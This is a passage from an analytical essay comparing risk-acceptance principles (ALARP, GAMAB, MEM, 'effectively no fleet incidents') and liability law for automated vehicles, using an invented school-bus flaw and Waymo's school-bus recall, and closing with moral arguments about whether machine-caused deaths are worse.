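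On the same accounting, ALARP favours launching the cars everywhere except on school-bus routes when the buses are running. That restriction would prevent about 5 more deaths in six months than a full launch, a benefit worth £5 million. The maker would have to accept it if it cost less than £10 million at the low factor, or £50 million at the high one. So ALARP would probably require the restriction now and the fix as soon as it was ready, but would not require the maker to keep every car off the road until then. Someone who thinks a death caused by a machine is worse than one caused by a person would reject this accounting, because it treats the two as equal.

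### What "globally" allows

GAMAB applies in France to guided transport, such as trains, metros and trams. As Haugen and Rausand give the rule, a new system must offer a level of risk "globally at least as good" as that of any equivalent existing system. If R is the total expected harm of each system for the same amount of transport, the condition is

R(new) ≤ R(existing).

"Globally" means that the comparison applies to total risk, so a designer may accept more accidents of one kind in exchange for fewer of another. Suppose a new metro line has doors along the platform edge. If the doors prevent eight deaths a year from falls onto the track but cause two when people get caught in them, the line is safer overall and passes. A rule applied to each hazard separately would forbid the doors, since no one died that way on the old line, and would rule out many other useful safety devices.

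The freedom that permits the platform doors also permits the school-bus flaw. The self-driving cars kill 60 people a year where human drivers kill 100, so they pass. At stopped buses they kill 15 children where human drivers kill 5, so they would fail if GAMAB applied separately to that hazard or to those children, but as worded it doesn't. The two cases differ because the people at risk from the metro doors are mostly the passengers the doors protect from falling, whereas the school-bus flaw shifts risk onto children. A regulator could allow trade-offs between hazards but not between groups of people. The metro would still pass under that rule, but the cars would fail.

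GAMAB gives much the same result as the net-benefit threshold until automated vehicles are themselves an existing system. After the fix, the first maker's fleet kills 45 people a year. If a rival then introduces cars that would kill 60, they are still safer than human drivers and meet the net-benefit threshold. Under GAMAB, though, a regulator could compare them with the first fleet and reject them. Haugen and Rausand therefore think the principle leads to continuous improvement. Strictly, it only requires new systems to be no worse than existing ones, so improvement depends on somebody choosing to build a safer one.

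GAMAB also treats the existing level of harm as acceptable, whether or not it should be. RVS, a German group working on system safety, raises this problem in discussing a standard that defines tolerable risk by "current values of society". At the time, Germans had about a 1 in 15,000 chance of dying on the road each year, and they kept driving. RVS asks whether that makes the risk acceptable. People may drive because they have no other way to get to work. A defender of GAMAB could reply that the comparison only assumes society will keep using the existing system in the meantime. Although that is a fair reason to allow a replacement, it hardly justifies letting the maker stop improving it once it causes no more deaths than the existing system.

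Railway engineers don't rely on GAMAB alone. *Railway applications* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission's counterpart to the European railway standard EN 50126, presents ALARP, MEM and GAMAB in a non-binding annex as examples of how to set a limit. It uses a newer name for GAMAB, GAME, which replaces "as good" with "equivalent". The main text lets engineers choose between following a code of practice, comparing the new system with a reference system (the idea behind GAMAB), and estimating the risk explicitly. The standard sets no safety targets for particular railways.

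### A cap based on the safest age group

MEM starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die. The word "endogenous" suggests deaths from natural causes, and people sometimes describe the principle that way. But Haugen and Rausand define the rate as deaths from "technological facts", which include work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. In developed countries it is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, and the principle sets it at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not raise it significantly, and the limit on the increase is 1 in 100,000, a twentieth of the reference rate:

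R(new) ≤ (2 × 10⁻⁴) / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

That is 10 in a million. The machines in the example kill 60 people among 10 million, or 6 in a million, so they pass. For the bus-riding children, the flaw alone causes 30 deaths per million, three times the cap. Even if the maker launched now and fixed the flaw after six months, the flaw would add 15 deaths per million for the year, still above the cap. Unlike GAMAB, MEM limits the risk to a person, so it is natural to apply it to the people at greatest risk, but an engineer can still hide the problem by averaging over the whole population.

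The cap can also forbid a large improvement. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 115 per million inhabitants. If machines did all the driving and were 90 per cent safer, they would save about 35,000 lives a year but still exceed the cap, with 11.5 deaths per million. Human driving exceeds the cap by a factor of more than eleven, but it doesn't need approval to continue.

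One reply is that MEM limits an *increase* in risk, so an engineer should subtract the risk posed by the human drivers being replaced. The American fleet would then pass easily. In the school-bus example, most people's risk falls, but a bus-riding child's total risk rises by 15 per million, still above the cap. This reading permits cars that make everyone safer and forbids a large transfer of risk, so it is more useful for automated vehicles than the usual reading.

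A small fleet can pass either version even if its cars are very dangerous. If machines did 1 per cent of American driving and were eight times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 9 people per million inhabitants and stay under the cap. The limit also applies to each system separately, so the result depends on what counts as a system. Twenty systems that each used their full allowance would double the reference rate. If ten taxi companies ran equally dangerous fleets in the same city, each might claim its own allowance.

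The reference rate is also out of date. In 1999, 145 in a million British boys aged 5 to 14 and 115 in a million girls died from *all* causes, according to HSE's 2001 document. Both rates were already well below the 200 in a million used in MEM for deaths from technology alone, and child mortality has continued to fall in almost every country. A cap set at a twentieth of the average of those two British rates would be 6.5 in a million, and the school-bus machine's overall rate of 6 would barely pass. A cap based only on deaths from technology would be lower still. Keeping the old figure lets makers know the target in advance, but the figure no longer reflects the death rate that MEM is meant to measure.

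### Where the principles stand

| Principle | Whole region | Bus-riding children | What it requires about the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | Passes, 60 deaths against 100 | Would fail, 15 against 5 at stopped buses | Nothing, if the total is good enough |
| MEM | Passes, 6 per million against a cap of 10 | Fails, 30 per million | A reduction only where someone's risk exceeds the cap |
| ALARP | Tolerable band | Tolerable band | A fix, unless it costs more than k times £15 million a year |

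GAMAB is close to the net-benefit threshold, since both compare totals and don't distinguish flaws the maker could remove from those it couldn't. ALARP is closer to the deontic design standard, because it requires the maker to take whatever reasonable measures remain. Under ALARP, a maker whose cars kill 60 people can't defend the school-bus flaw by pointing out that human drivers kill 100.

Unlike the deontic design standard, ALARP also limits how much the maker has to spend. HSE rejects always requiring the best available technology, since that would make furniture factories adopt the clean rooms of drug manufacturers. But ALARP is stricter in that it covers reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones, so a maker can't escape it by avoiding tests that might reveal a flaw. The main difference from the deontic standard is that ALARP lets a maker release a car with a known and removable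 flaw if removing it would cost enough. HSE describes its scheme as a mixture, in which an upper limit on risk protects everyone as a matter of right, and decisions below that limit depend mainly on weighing costs and benefits.

MEM fits neither standard. It gives each person some protection against being sacrificed to reduce total harm, but under MEM it doesn't matter whether the maker knew of a flaw or could have removed it. If a known, removable flaw killed 15 adults and the risk were spread evenly over the 10 million inhabitants, each person's risk from it would be only 1.5 in a million, so MEM would permit the flaw even though the deontic standard forbids it.

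### Who chooses the limit

A maker that can choose its own test has a reason to choose an easy one. The school-bus car passes GAMAB as worded, and it passes MEM if the maker averages over the whole region. The maker could choose either test and avoid ALARP, the only one of the three that would require it to fix the flaw whatever the averages.

Norway's offshore oil regulations require companies to write their own acceptance criteria for major accidents. The Norwegian petroleum safety regulator, PSA, has concluded that weak criteria are the right business choice, and that criteria of this kind generally don't lead companies to reduce risk further. *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (2012) argues that the state should set the criteria instead. PSA sees ALARP as the alternative, but finds it hard to make ALARP work as intended without also regulating the process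 companies use to apply it.

European rules for automated vehicles have a similar weakness. A 2022 EU regulation makes manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own systems, as Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core*. Manufacturers can't take these criteria from ISO 26262, which gives no explicit ones and relies on measures that engineers already believe to be adequate. Salem and colleagues think this worked for driver assistance because a human driver could overrule the system, so the driver's ability served as the reference for acceptable risk. A car with no driver lacks that reference, so its manufacturer has to supply one.

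### Effectively no fleet incidents

A more radical criticism is that all these principles allow too much risk. *What is an acceptable risk?* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, previews a proposal called "effectively no fleet incidents". The proposal starts from the record of mature safety-critical systems in ordinary cars, which cause almost no accidents. Existing acceptance principles, including positive risk balance, instead allow a rate of deaths that looks tiny to one driver but predicts accidents across a large fleet.

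Fraunhofer's example is a rate of one death per billion hours. If 100,000 cars each use a system for 1,000 hours, the total is 100 million hours, the expected number of deaths is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is nearly 10 per cent. With a million cars and 5,000 hours each, the expected number is 5. Fraunhofer wants the probability to be so low that nobody expects a single critical event during the product's lifetime.

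The method counts violations of safety goals, the top-level safety requirements that carmakers write under ISO 26262, and avoids counting deaths where possible. Engineers weight each violation by how dangerous it is. The simplest weighting uses the standard's own scale, which grades how demanding each goal is from A to D. A violation at level D counts as one, and each step down divides the weight by ten, so a hundred violations at level B count the same as one at D. Engineers can use finer weights, but these depend on expert judgement. Fraunhofer concedes that the method may be unusable where experts can't make a reasonable estimate.

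The school-bus car would fail by a wide margin. Suppose its fleet drives past 30,000 stopped buses a year, and experts judge that one violation in a hundred is as critical as the worst malfunction of an ordinary car. The weighted total would be 300 a year, against a target of effectively zero. Neither the total number of deaths on the region's roads nor the number of people human drivers kill would affect the result.

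That makes sense for a faulty brake or steering system, which doesn't replace the driver. If carmakers can already build such parts so that a whole fleet almost never suffers a dangerous failure, they have little excuse for holding a new driver-assistance feature to a lower standard. The case is weaker for software that does all the driving. Americans suffer about one road death per 100 million miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one every 4 million hours, or 250 times the rate in Fraunhofer's example. A regulator who required self-driving software to beat the rate in that example would reject cars that were 100 times as safe as human drivers.

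Nobody could confirm such a rate by driving, either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet suffers less than one critical event per billion hours, a company would need to drive 3 billion hours without one, or about 75 billion miles. Makers would have to analyse and test individual faults instead. Fraunhofer's plan is narrower than a general rule for release. Fraunhofer would prefer to apply it only to hazardous behaviour that engineers can describe in the terms of ISO 26262, and accepts that numerical criteria capture only part of a system's safety. Within those limits, a regulator could use the plan alongside a human baseline, tolerating almost no specified faults, such as failing to stop for a school bus, and comparing the system with human drivers on everything else.

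## The duty not to release a known flaw

American and European law comes close to the deontic design standard in several places, though no statute sets it out in full. Regulators look for particular dangerous behaviours, and courts ask whether a particular design choice, or the driving in a particular incident, was good enough, so a good average safety record is rarely a defence with either.

### Unreasonable risk and recalls

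Carmakers in the United States don't need a licence to release a new model. They certify that it meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can audit them afterwards. Those standards cover features such as rear-view cameras and crash protection, but barely cover how a computer drives. NHTSA's main power over an automated vehicle is therefore the recall, which requires the maker to fix a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

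Koopman and Widen list the factors that determine whether a risk is unreasonable under American regulations, including how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, whether other designs are available, and whether the maker could feasibly eliminate the risk. In principle, a regulator could count the lives a car saves as part of its usefulness, but NHTSA judges one behaviour at a time. In 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The case for that recall didn't depend on whether Teslas crashed more often than other cars.

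NHTSA doesn't always need to know the exact technical cause before it acts. Koopman and Widen describe a recall that followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, in which 15 people were injured and one died. Nobody had isolated a reproducible fault, but the crashes had enough in common for NHTSA to act.

### Defective design

A person injured by a product can sue its maker. Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. It contains the reasonable-alternative-design test mentioned earlier, under which leaving out the alternative must also have made the product not reasonably safe. Courts usually decide what is reasonable by weighing the cost of the change against the harm it would prevent. Let M be the yearly deaths the product causes as sold, M′ the deaths it would cause with the change, v the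 money value of preventing a death, and C the yearly cost of the change. The alternative is roughly reasonable when

C < v × (M − M′).

This is the ALARP test with no extra weight on safety. It doesn't depend on H, the number of people human drivers would kill. In the school-bus example, M is 60 and M′ is 45, so the fix would save 15 lives a year whether H is 100 or 50. If H is 100, the maker can truthfully say that its cars save 40 lives a year, but this doesn't rebut the claim that they could have saved 55.

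The product's overall safety matters in one respect, because under the Restatement an alternative isn't reasonable if it would introduce dangers at least as great as the one it removes. A maker could therefore defend the school-bus behaviour by proving that any fix would cause as many deaths elsewhere. The alternative must also have been available. If the fix takes six months, the family of a child killed in the first month would have to propose something else, such as keeping the cars off bus routes while school buses are running.

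The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive lists circumstances for courts to consider, including foreseeable uses, any ability to keep learning after release, and any recall. The list doesn't include injuries the product prevents elsewhere, although courts must consider all relevant circumstances. A later update doesn't in itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so makers can improve their software without conceding every past claim.

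Makers will generally have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. They can't rely on their own failure to look for it. They remain liable for defects that their updates introduce, or that they leave in place by not supplying a necessary safety update. Few families could analyse a car's driving software, so a court may presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

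If an automated vehicle has a software flaw, a court might treat the whole fleet as defective. In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators under the old directive. It held that if a group of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the group as defective without proof that each one is. Automated vehicles that run the same software are at least as alike as devices from one production series.

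### Negligence by a computer driver

Negligence is a failure to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen want to hold computer drivers to the same standard as human ones, and to make the manufacturer responsible. They imagine a car whose maker invites the owner to take a nap. While the owner sleeps, the car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing, and the police arrest the owner. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse is normally enough to make a human driver negligent. American law hasn't settled who is responsible when a computer is driving.

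A negligence claim would be much cheaper for the victim's family than a claim of defective design, because they would have to prove that the car ran the light but wouldn't need experts to examine its software and propose a better version. The German ethics commission preferred product liability for such cases, whereas Koopman and Widen think victims should be able to use both negligence and product liability.

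A good record doesn't excuse negligence. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives doesn't get a "coupon for one free homicide". A motorist who runs a red light while drunk is still guilty after 40 years of clean driving, though that record may reduce the sentence.

The comparison fits avoidable machine errors better than unavoidable ones. A person who saves 1,000 lives and commits a homicide could have saved those lives without killing anyone. Similarly, the maker of a machine with a known, avoidable flaw can remove the flaw and keep the benefits. But if a fleet's crashes and its safety benefits come from the same software, and nobody knows how to prevent the crashes without losing the benefits, a rule against the crashes in effect bans the fleet.

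Koopman and Widen would also require a fleet to do better than human drivers in total crashes, not just in those that are its fault. They describe a fleet that brakes unpredictably, so that other drivers run into the back of its cars twice as often as usual. The driver behind is legally at fault each time, but the extra crashes still hurt people.

NHTSA already describes one crash investigation in language close to that of negligence. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

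### Waymo and the school buses

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its trouble with school buses began with a software update dated 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as blocking the bus.

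On 22 September, somebody filmed a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one media report, but it reasoned that other incidents were likely because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

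Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month. On 30 October a company safety committee approved an urgent fix, which Waymo installed on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Cameras on Austin school district buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD put the average at 1.5 violations a week and complained that five had occurred after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district. Those five happened while the fix was still being rolled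 out, so they don't show that the completed fix had failed.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", a district official told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The company did bring two cars to a district parking lot in December to test them with seven buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would suspend service at those times, had a fix, or planned a recall.

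On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus while students were getting on. The district told Fox Business that the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The vehicles already had the new software, so the recall required no further repairs.

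Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the flaw and no collisions, and said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. The Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed the updated cars handled these situations better than people do. The company still recalled the earlier software, although the flaw had injured nobody and the fleet had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

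The violations continued into the new year. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one from 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop. If all five had human drivers, the Waymo behaved no worse than the traffic around it, and better while it was stopped.

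By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than it had counted before the fix was complete, according to Ekbatani (2026). If schools were open for about five and a half weeks in that period, the old rate would have produced about eight. Even if the fix had changed nothing, there would be five or fewer violations about one time in six, so we can't tell from the Austin figures alone whether it helped.

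On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The blog Bot Mutiny, in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has not found that the fix failed.

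Both statements could be true. The incidents NHTSA counted could mostly have happened between November 2025 and March 2026, with few or none since. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between March and the query. At its early-winter rate, Austin alone would have recorded nearly 20 violations in that time. If the district was still ticketing Waymo as before, having no citations would be good evidence that later changes worked. But it would also mean that the cars kept passing buses for months after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

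The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving for more than eight hours every school day. By Waymo's figures, its cars in Austin have about 2.7 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so handing that driving back to people would probably have led to some injuries. The district's case rests on the severity of the accident it feared and on Waymo's inability to promise that it wouldn't happen. A narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at the scheduled times, might have reduced that danger while handing much less driving back to people.

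Waymo has accepted restrictions for other flaws. When its cars drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). Waymo (2026) told the regulator that, after the freeway pause described earlier, it began returning cars to freeways on 25 June 2026, nine days after it started installing new software. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again without a collision. Waymo has now recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for this fault, and its remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. Its other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

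### Koopman and Widen's six criteria

Koopman and Widen combine legal and engineering requirements like these into six criteria, all of which a vehicle must meet. The table applies them to the invented car in the school-bus example.

| Criterion | What it requires | The car in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human drivers cause in comparable conditions and vehicles | Passes |
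| Limited risk transfer | No net shift of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups | Fails |
| No negligent driving | Almost no driving that would be negligent in a person, and good defensive driving | Fails |
| Industry standards | Development that follows the industry's own safety standards | Depends on the maker |
| No unreasonable risk | Each dangerous behaviour reduced to a reasonable level | Fails until the maker fixes or avoids the flaw |
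| Ethics and equity | Openness, accountability, and no shifting of blame onto test drivers or customers | Depends on the maker |

They support the criteria with the case mentioned earlier, in which total deaths halve but every victim is a child at a school bus. A better test of the deontic design standard is a related case in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent and every remaining death occurs because an automated vehicle rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer, and the victims need not be especially vulnerable. The remaining objections are that the vehicles break the law and that their maker could presumably program them to stop. A supporter of the net-benefit threshold would want that change too, but wouldn't keep the vehicles off the road in the meantime.

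Koopman and Widen's case is largely a prediction that the public won't accept such outcomes. They may be right, but public acceptance doesn't determine whether a policy is morally justified. Their argument from evidence is stronger. Engineers can test before release whether a car stops for a school bus, but nobody can confirm a modest reduction in deaths until a fleet has driven an enormous distance. A regulator who requires such faults to be fixed can therefore check for them before anyone knows whether the cars reduce deaths overall.

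The criteria don't account for the people human drivers kill while a maker works on a flaw. Koopman and Widen also don't say how rare negligent driving must be to count as "vanishingly small". Someone who applied the criteria strictly could keep a much safer vehicle off the road over a fault that almost never hurts anyone.

### The case for tolerating known flaws

Every complex product has known flaws, and engineers can't work on all of them at once. Suppose a team working on a car can spend the next six months either removing a known flaw that kills two people a year or improving the braking in general, which would save ten. Under the deontic design standard, the team would fix the known flaw first because the maker can name it, while the other ten deaths have many causes. A maker that followed the standard strictly would save fewer people.

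Fixes can also create new flaws. Waymo's school-bus problem came from an update that changed the car's predictions and disrupted a feature that had worked before. A maker that has to remove every flaw immediately will have less time to test each fix. Waymo took 18 days to validate and install its fix after approving it, and its cars continued to receive citations during that time. Updating every car on the first day would have ended that risk sooner, but any mistake in the new software would have affected the whole fleet at once. The risk of new flaws is more a reason to test carefully than a reason to leave the known flaw alone, since a maker can restrict the cars or go back to an older version while it works on the fix.

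Liability can discourage a maker from releasing a safer product because the maker pays for the deaths its product causes but isn't credited for those it prevents. If the maker in the example launches now, it may owe damages for the 7.5 deaths the flaw is expected to cause in six months. It owes nothing if it waits, even though 20 more people die. Lawsuits similarly drove several American makers out of the market for whooping-cough vaccine in the 1980s, and in 1986 Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme to protect the supply.

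However, the maker can still release the car, pay damages to the children's families and make a profit if the car has few enough crashes overall. The families would have someone to claim from, and the maker would have a reason to fix the flaw quickly. A supporter of the net-benefit threshold could accept liability on those terms, but the launch would still violate the deontic design standard. Punitive damages are harder for the maker to absorb. American juries can award them when a company consciously disregards a danger, so the maker is most exposed to them when it knew about the flaw.

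### When a flaw in a learned system is known

Makers train parts of an automated vehicle's software on examples instead of writing every rule by hand. As a result, a car may pass a school bus even though nobody at the company decided that it should, and engineers may find no single instruction to delete. The car may also behave correctly in nearly all such situations and fail in a few, so a "repeatable" fault has to mean one that recurs at some rate in situations of a certain kind.

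Whether something counts as a known flaw depends on how one describes the situation. The description can be so broad that every car has the known flaw of sometimes crashing, or so detailed that each crash is unique and reveals no flaw. A workable rule would be to count a flaw as known once the maker can describe in advance a kind of situation in which the car does something dangerous much more often than it otherwise would. "Stopped school bus with its lights flashing" is such a description, and Waymo could have used it before anyone had found the cause.

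On that reading, Waymo probably didn't release a known flaw in August 2025. It knew of one by October, when its engineers traced the rise in incidents. It also matters whether Waymo should have known earlier, because a duty that covers only known flaws gives makers a reason not to look for them. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks and roughly 14 million miles of driving, or about one every 1.2 million miles, so a road trial of 100,000 miles would probably have missed the fault. But American carmakers know their cars will meet school buses, and simulating bus stops before each release might have caught it.

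A fix is also hard to verify. Retraining a learned system can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so engineers have to repeat their other tests too. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car fails at fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error, by the formula used earlier for fleets without a death. A test with two cars and seven buses in a parking lot can reveal a gross fault, but it can't establish a rate that low.

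The immediate cause of the 12 January incident was a remote worker's wrong answer, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could release a car from a correct stop. Waymo could have made the car wait until the bus folded in its stop arm, whatever the worker said. Some cars would then have been stuck behind buses with faulty lights, or would have blocked buses that needed to get past, which is the problem Waymo's original feature was meant to solve. Almost any flaw is avoidable if makers accept enough stranded cars, so the deontic design standard can't be applied until it limits how much disruption they must accept, as the word "reasonable" does in the American test.

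## Whether a death caused by a machine is morally worse

In the school-bus example, launching the car at once would lead to 20 fewer deaths in six months than waiting for the fix. Someone who still wants the maker to wait may think that a death from a machine is worse than a death at the hands of a human driver. Suppose the human-caused death counts as 1 and the machine-caused death as w. An immediate launch, with its 30 deaths, is then worse than waiting, with its 50, if

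30w > 50,

so w has to be above about 1.7. But a weight above 2.2 would keep even the repaired car off the road, since it would kill 45 people a year where human drivers kill 100. If only the 7.5 deaths from the flaw carry the extra weight, the condition becomes 22.5 + 7.5w > 50, and each of them has to count for more than 3.7 ordinary deaths. Strict deontologists would refuse to set any such rate.

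People give four main reasons for treating these deaths as worse: a maker that releases the machine kills people, while one that waits only lets people die; the victims are not the people who would have died without the machine; the design was deliberate; and the people at risk never agreed to it. Each reason may depend on what the maker knew, so it helps to compare three versions of the example: the flaw is unknown at launch, known and fixable within six months (as before), or known but unfixable.

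An unfixable flaw is a realistic possibility. Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that training a car on a larger share of rare emergencies may make it worse at ordinary driving. Suppose every version that stops reliably for school buses causes at least 15 more deaths a year elsewhere, and buses are so common that the cars can't be kept away from them. The choice is then permanently between 60 deaths a year and 100. The deontic design standard allows this launch because the flaw is unavoidable, but some of the four reasons may still count against launching.

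### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. On a common view that Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, describes, I may let a stranger die if a rescue would endanger my own life, but I may not kill a bystander to save myself. Applied to cars, the argument runs as follows:

1. Killing is harder to justify than letting die.
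2. A maker that launches the car kills the people it hits.
3. A maker that waits only lets human drivers kill other people.
4. So the lives that the launch would save don't automatically justify the deaths it would cause.

The second premise covers all 60 of the machines' victims, including the 45 whose deaths had nothing to do with the flaw. It is equally true whether the flaw is unknown, fixable or unfixable, and it is still true after the car is repaired. An argument about killing in general therefore can't explain why a known flaw matters. Taken strictly, the argument would rule out every automated vehicle that ever killed anyone.

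The third premise is plausible for a maker, since a company that never built a car would not have killed the people human drivers hit. It is much less plausible for a regulator, which licenses human drivers as well as machines. If the regulator approves the cars, it lets machines kill 60 people a year, and if it refuses, it lets human drivers kill 100. Described this way, the regulator lets people die in either case and has no reason to prefer the larger number.

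Banning a safer car might even be worse than letting people die, because the regulator stops someone else from preventing deaths. Most of us would judge a person who held back a rope-thrower more harshly than one who failed to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer. The regulator could answer that it is restraining a company from killing children. Both descriptions are accurate, because the same cars would save some people and kill others. The regulator has a fair case for calling the ban restraint if the company can end it by fixing the flaw. But if the flaw is unfixable, the ban leads to 40 more deaths every year and the company can do nothing to lift it.

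A regulator also lacks the usual excuse for letting people die, that saving them would require too great a personal sacrifice. Kauppinen similarly contrasts a driver, who may be entitled to refuse to steer into a ravine to spare a sunbather, with a third party such as a programmer, who gives up nothing by choosing the fairer outcome. An official who signs a permit, like the programmer, has nothing to give up.

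### Different people die

Almost none of the 30 people the machines would kill in six months are among the 50 people that human drivers would have killed. The launch would therefore save about 50 people and kill about 30 others who would have lived, a net saving of 20 lives. Those 30 could complain that the maker sacrificed them for strangers.

Almost any imperfect safety measure leads to the deaths of some people who would have lived without it. The repaired car would kill some people who would have lived under human driving, and a new roundabout that halved the deaths at a junction would still lead to the deaths of some who would have lived under the old layout. If this complaint were decisive, it would rule out almost every change that makes roads safer.

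The usual reply is that nobody can know beforehand who the victims will be. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asks a member of the German ethics commission about a ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane even to save more people. The member answers that the people on the plane are real and identifiable, whereas programming cars to reduce casualties doesn't single anyone out.

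Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers a more exact version of this reply. Contractualists hold that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person separately. They compare individual complaints and don't add up small ones, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache. Risk makes this comparison harder because a person's complaint can differ before and after the harm occurs. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) judges complaints by each person's prospects beforehand.

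Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out an example that Frick uses. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. With a third, exactly 1,000 will die, and doctors already know which ones from their genes. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, for each child, compared with 8 for the paralysing one. Frick would choose the risky vaccine over the paralysing one because it gives every child better prospects, including those who die. He would reject the third because the children who die never had a chance of surviving.

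Someone who judges after the fact would choose the paralysing vaccine over either of the others, since a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. That approach is little help with cars, because people die under every option and, judged only by the strongest complaint, 60 deaths a year are no better than 100.

Frick's approach does give an answer in the school-bus example. The table shows each person's chance of dying on the road during the six months before the fix is ready.

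| Option | Bus-riding child, per million | Anyone else, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the fix | 9.75 | 4.75 |
| Launch everywhere now | 17.25 | 2.25 |
| Launch now except where the flaw shows | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Launching immediately instead of waiting raises a bus-riding child's risk by 7.5 in a million and lowers everyone else's by 2.5 in a million. The child's complaint against launching is therefore three times as strong as anyone else's complaint against waiting. Since different people's complaints can't be added together, the maker should wait, even though launching would make 9.5 million people safer. The restricted launch is better still, because it leaves everyone safer than waiting does.

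Now suppose the same flaw put all adults and children at equal risk. Each person's chance of dying in the six months would be 3 in a million if the maker launched and 5 in a million if it waited. Nobody would have a complaint against launching, even though the maker knew of the flaw and could remove it. Frick's view therefore supports an objection to risk transfer, but not the deontic design standard itself.

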